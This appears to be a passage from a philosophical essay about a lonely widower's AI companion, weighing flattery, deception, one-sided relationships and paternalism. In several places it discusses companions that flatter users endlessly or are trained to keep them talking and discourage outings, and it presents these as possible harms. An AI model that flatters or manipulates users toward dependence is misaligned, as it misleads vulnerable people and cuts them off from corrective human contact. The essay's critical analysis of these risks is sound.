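Loneliness is unpleasant, but it is also a signal that something is missing. The widower has lost that signal, along with the people who might have noticed things he didn't. A man at the lunch club might have remarked that the widower had lost weight, or that his story about the new financial adviser sounded odd.

Paul Bloom, a psychologist at the University of Toronto, thinks AI companions may have a place in the lives of elderly people. But he also thinks we benefit from people who disagree with us and don't want to hear every story we tell, and he worries that endless flattery does psychological harm. Leuenberger's *How AI Companions Influence Who You Take Yourself to Be* makes a related point about how people form a picture of themselves. A man may come to think he is funny because others laugh at his jokes, but if his only audience laughs at every joke, he can't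 learn from the laughter whether any of them are funny.

The same problem would be worse for a society. A government, or its rivals, can learn from complaints what has gone wrong. If companions kept everyone equally cheerful through a good harvest and a famine, people wouldn't notice the famine until they were hungry, when it would be harder to prevent. Even a hedonist would have to count the suffering that followed as a loss.

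Pearce designed his gradients to keep such signals, but someone would have to decide which events lower people's mood, and by how much. If a government let hunger lower people's mood but not censorship, its citizens would correct some of its mistakes and never notice others. Hedonism itself might be a mistake. If something other than pleasure matters, people who still feel dissatisfied may discover it, but Inglis's blissful population would have no reason to look.

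### Is a one-sided relationship a deception?

The philosopher Shelly Kagan imagined a businessman who dies believing that his family and colleagues loved him, when all of them were deceiving him for their own gain. Most people think he had a worse life than a man whose family really loved him, even if both men felt exactly the same. The widower seems to be in a better position than the businessman, because he knows that his companion is software and not a person who loves him.

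But a user can know that his companion is an AI and still be wrong about it. When it says it missed him, he may treat this like an actor's line, in which case nobody has deceived him, but late at night he may half believe it. In the steering trial by Kirk and colleagues, people who used a warm model for a month were slightly more inclined to think that AI is conscious. He may also be wrong about the company's motives. If the company trained the companion to keep him talking, and he thinks it encourages him to stay in because it understands how tired he is, he resembles the businessman after all.

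Daniel Dennett, a philosopher of mind, would have gone further. In a 2023 article for *The Atlantic*, he argued that companies that make "counterfeit people" should face penalties like those for counterfeiting money, because such fakes threaten the trust on which a free society depends. This doesn't seem to apply to a companion that says it is an AI, and Dennett wanted AI systems to carry a mark that would identify them. But he also thought that people can hardly help treating anything that talks sensibly as a person, and that even experts find this difficult to resist. If he was right, labelling the companion as an AI wouldn't make the widower much less susceptible to it.

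Other philosophers would start from the relationship. The Prindle Institute (2025) sees no good reason to think chatbots are conscious, but describes another approach, from the philosopher of technology Mark Coeckelbergh. If an elderly woman is attached to Paro, a robot seal, and regards it as a pet, he would ask about that relationship as well as the robot's properties. Many users would agree. In Sahandi and Banks's survey, those who felt closest to their AI were the least lonely. Knox and colleagues, whose paper is mostly about harm, allow that companions might increase users' autonomy and improve their relationships with other people. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, gives the older example of Second Life, a virtual world where people have found meaning and fulfilment while knowing it was simulated.

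A relationship can therefore be one-sided without being deceptive, as when a reader loves a dead novelist. The widower's relationship would be deceptive if somebody were profiting from a false belief he held, and he can't rule that out without knowing how the company trained his companion.

### Who has the right to interfere?

Critics of the widower's choice face the charge of paternalism, which means overriding someone's decision for his own good. The charge is strong if they want to take his companion away, because he is an adult and is harming nobody. They would make him miserable now on a guess that he might be happier with friends he has already failed to find.

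It is much weaker against measures that leave the decision with him. Someone from the lunch club could ring and offer him a lift. A law could require the company to let him keep his conversation history, or stop it from training the companion to discourage outings. Such a law restricts the company and gives him more options. The company shapes his choices in any case, because it has to decide how the companion responds when he mentions the club. Kirk and colleagues treat balancing AI companionship against the wish to keep human relationships as one of the main dilemmas designers have to resolve.

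Extending his case to a whole population changes the objection, because other people then have something at stake. If most citizens retreat into contented evenings at home, those who never wanted a companion will also live under a government that few people watch, and so will everyone's children. The widower can consent to risks in his own life but not in theirs. His neighbours therefore have a reason to regulate the company, and they don't have to know better than he does what makes him happy. He still has no duty to go out and make friends, which would be cruel to demand of a lonely man of 78.
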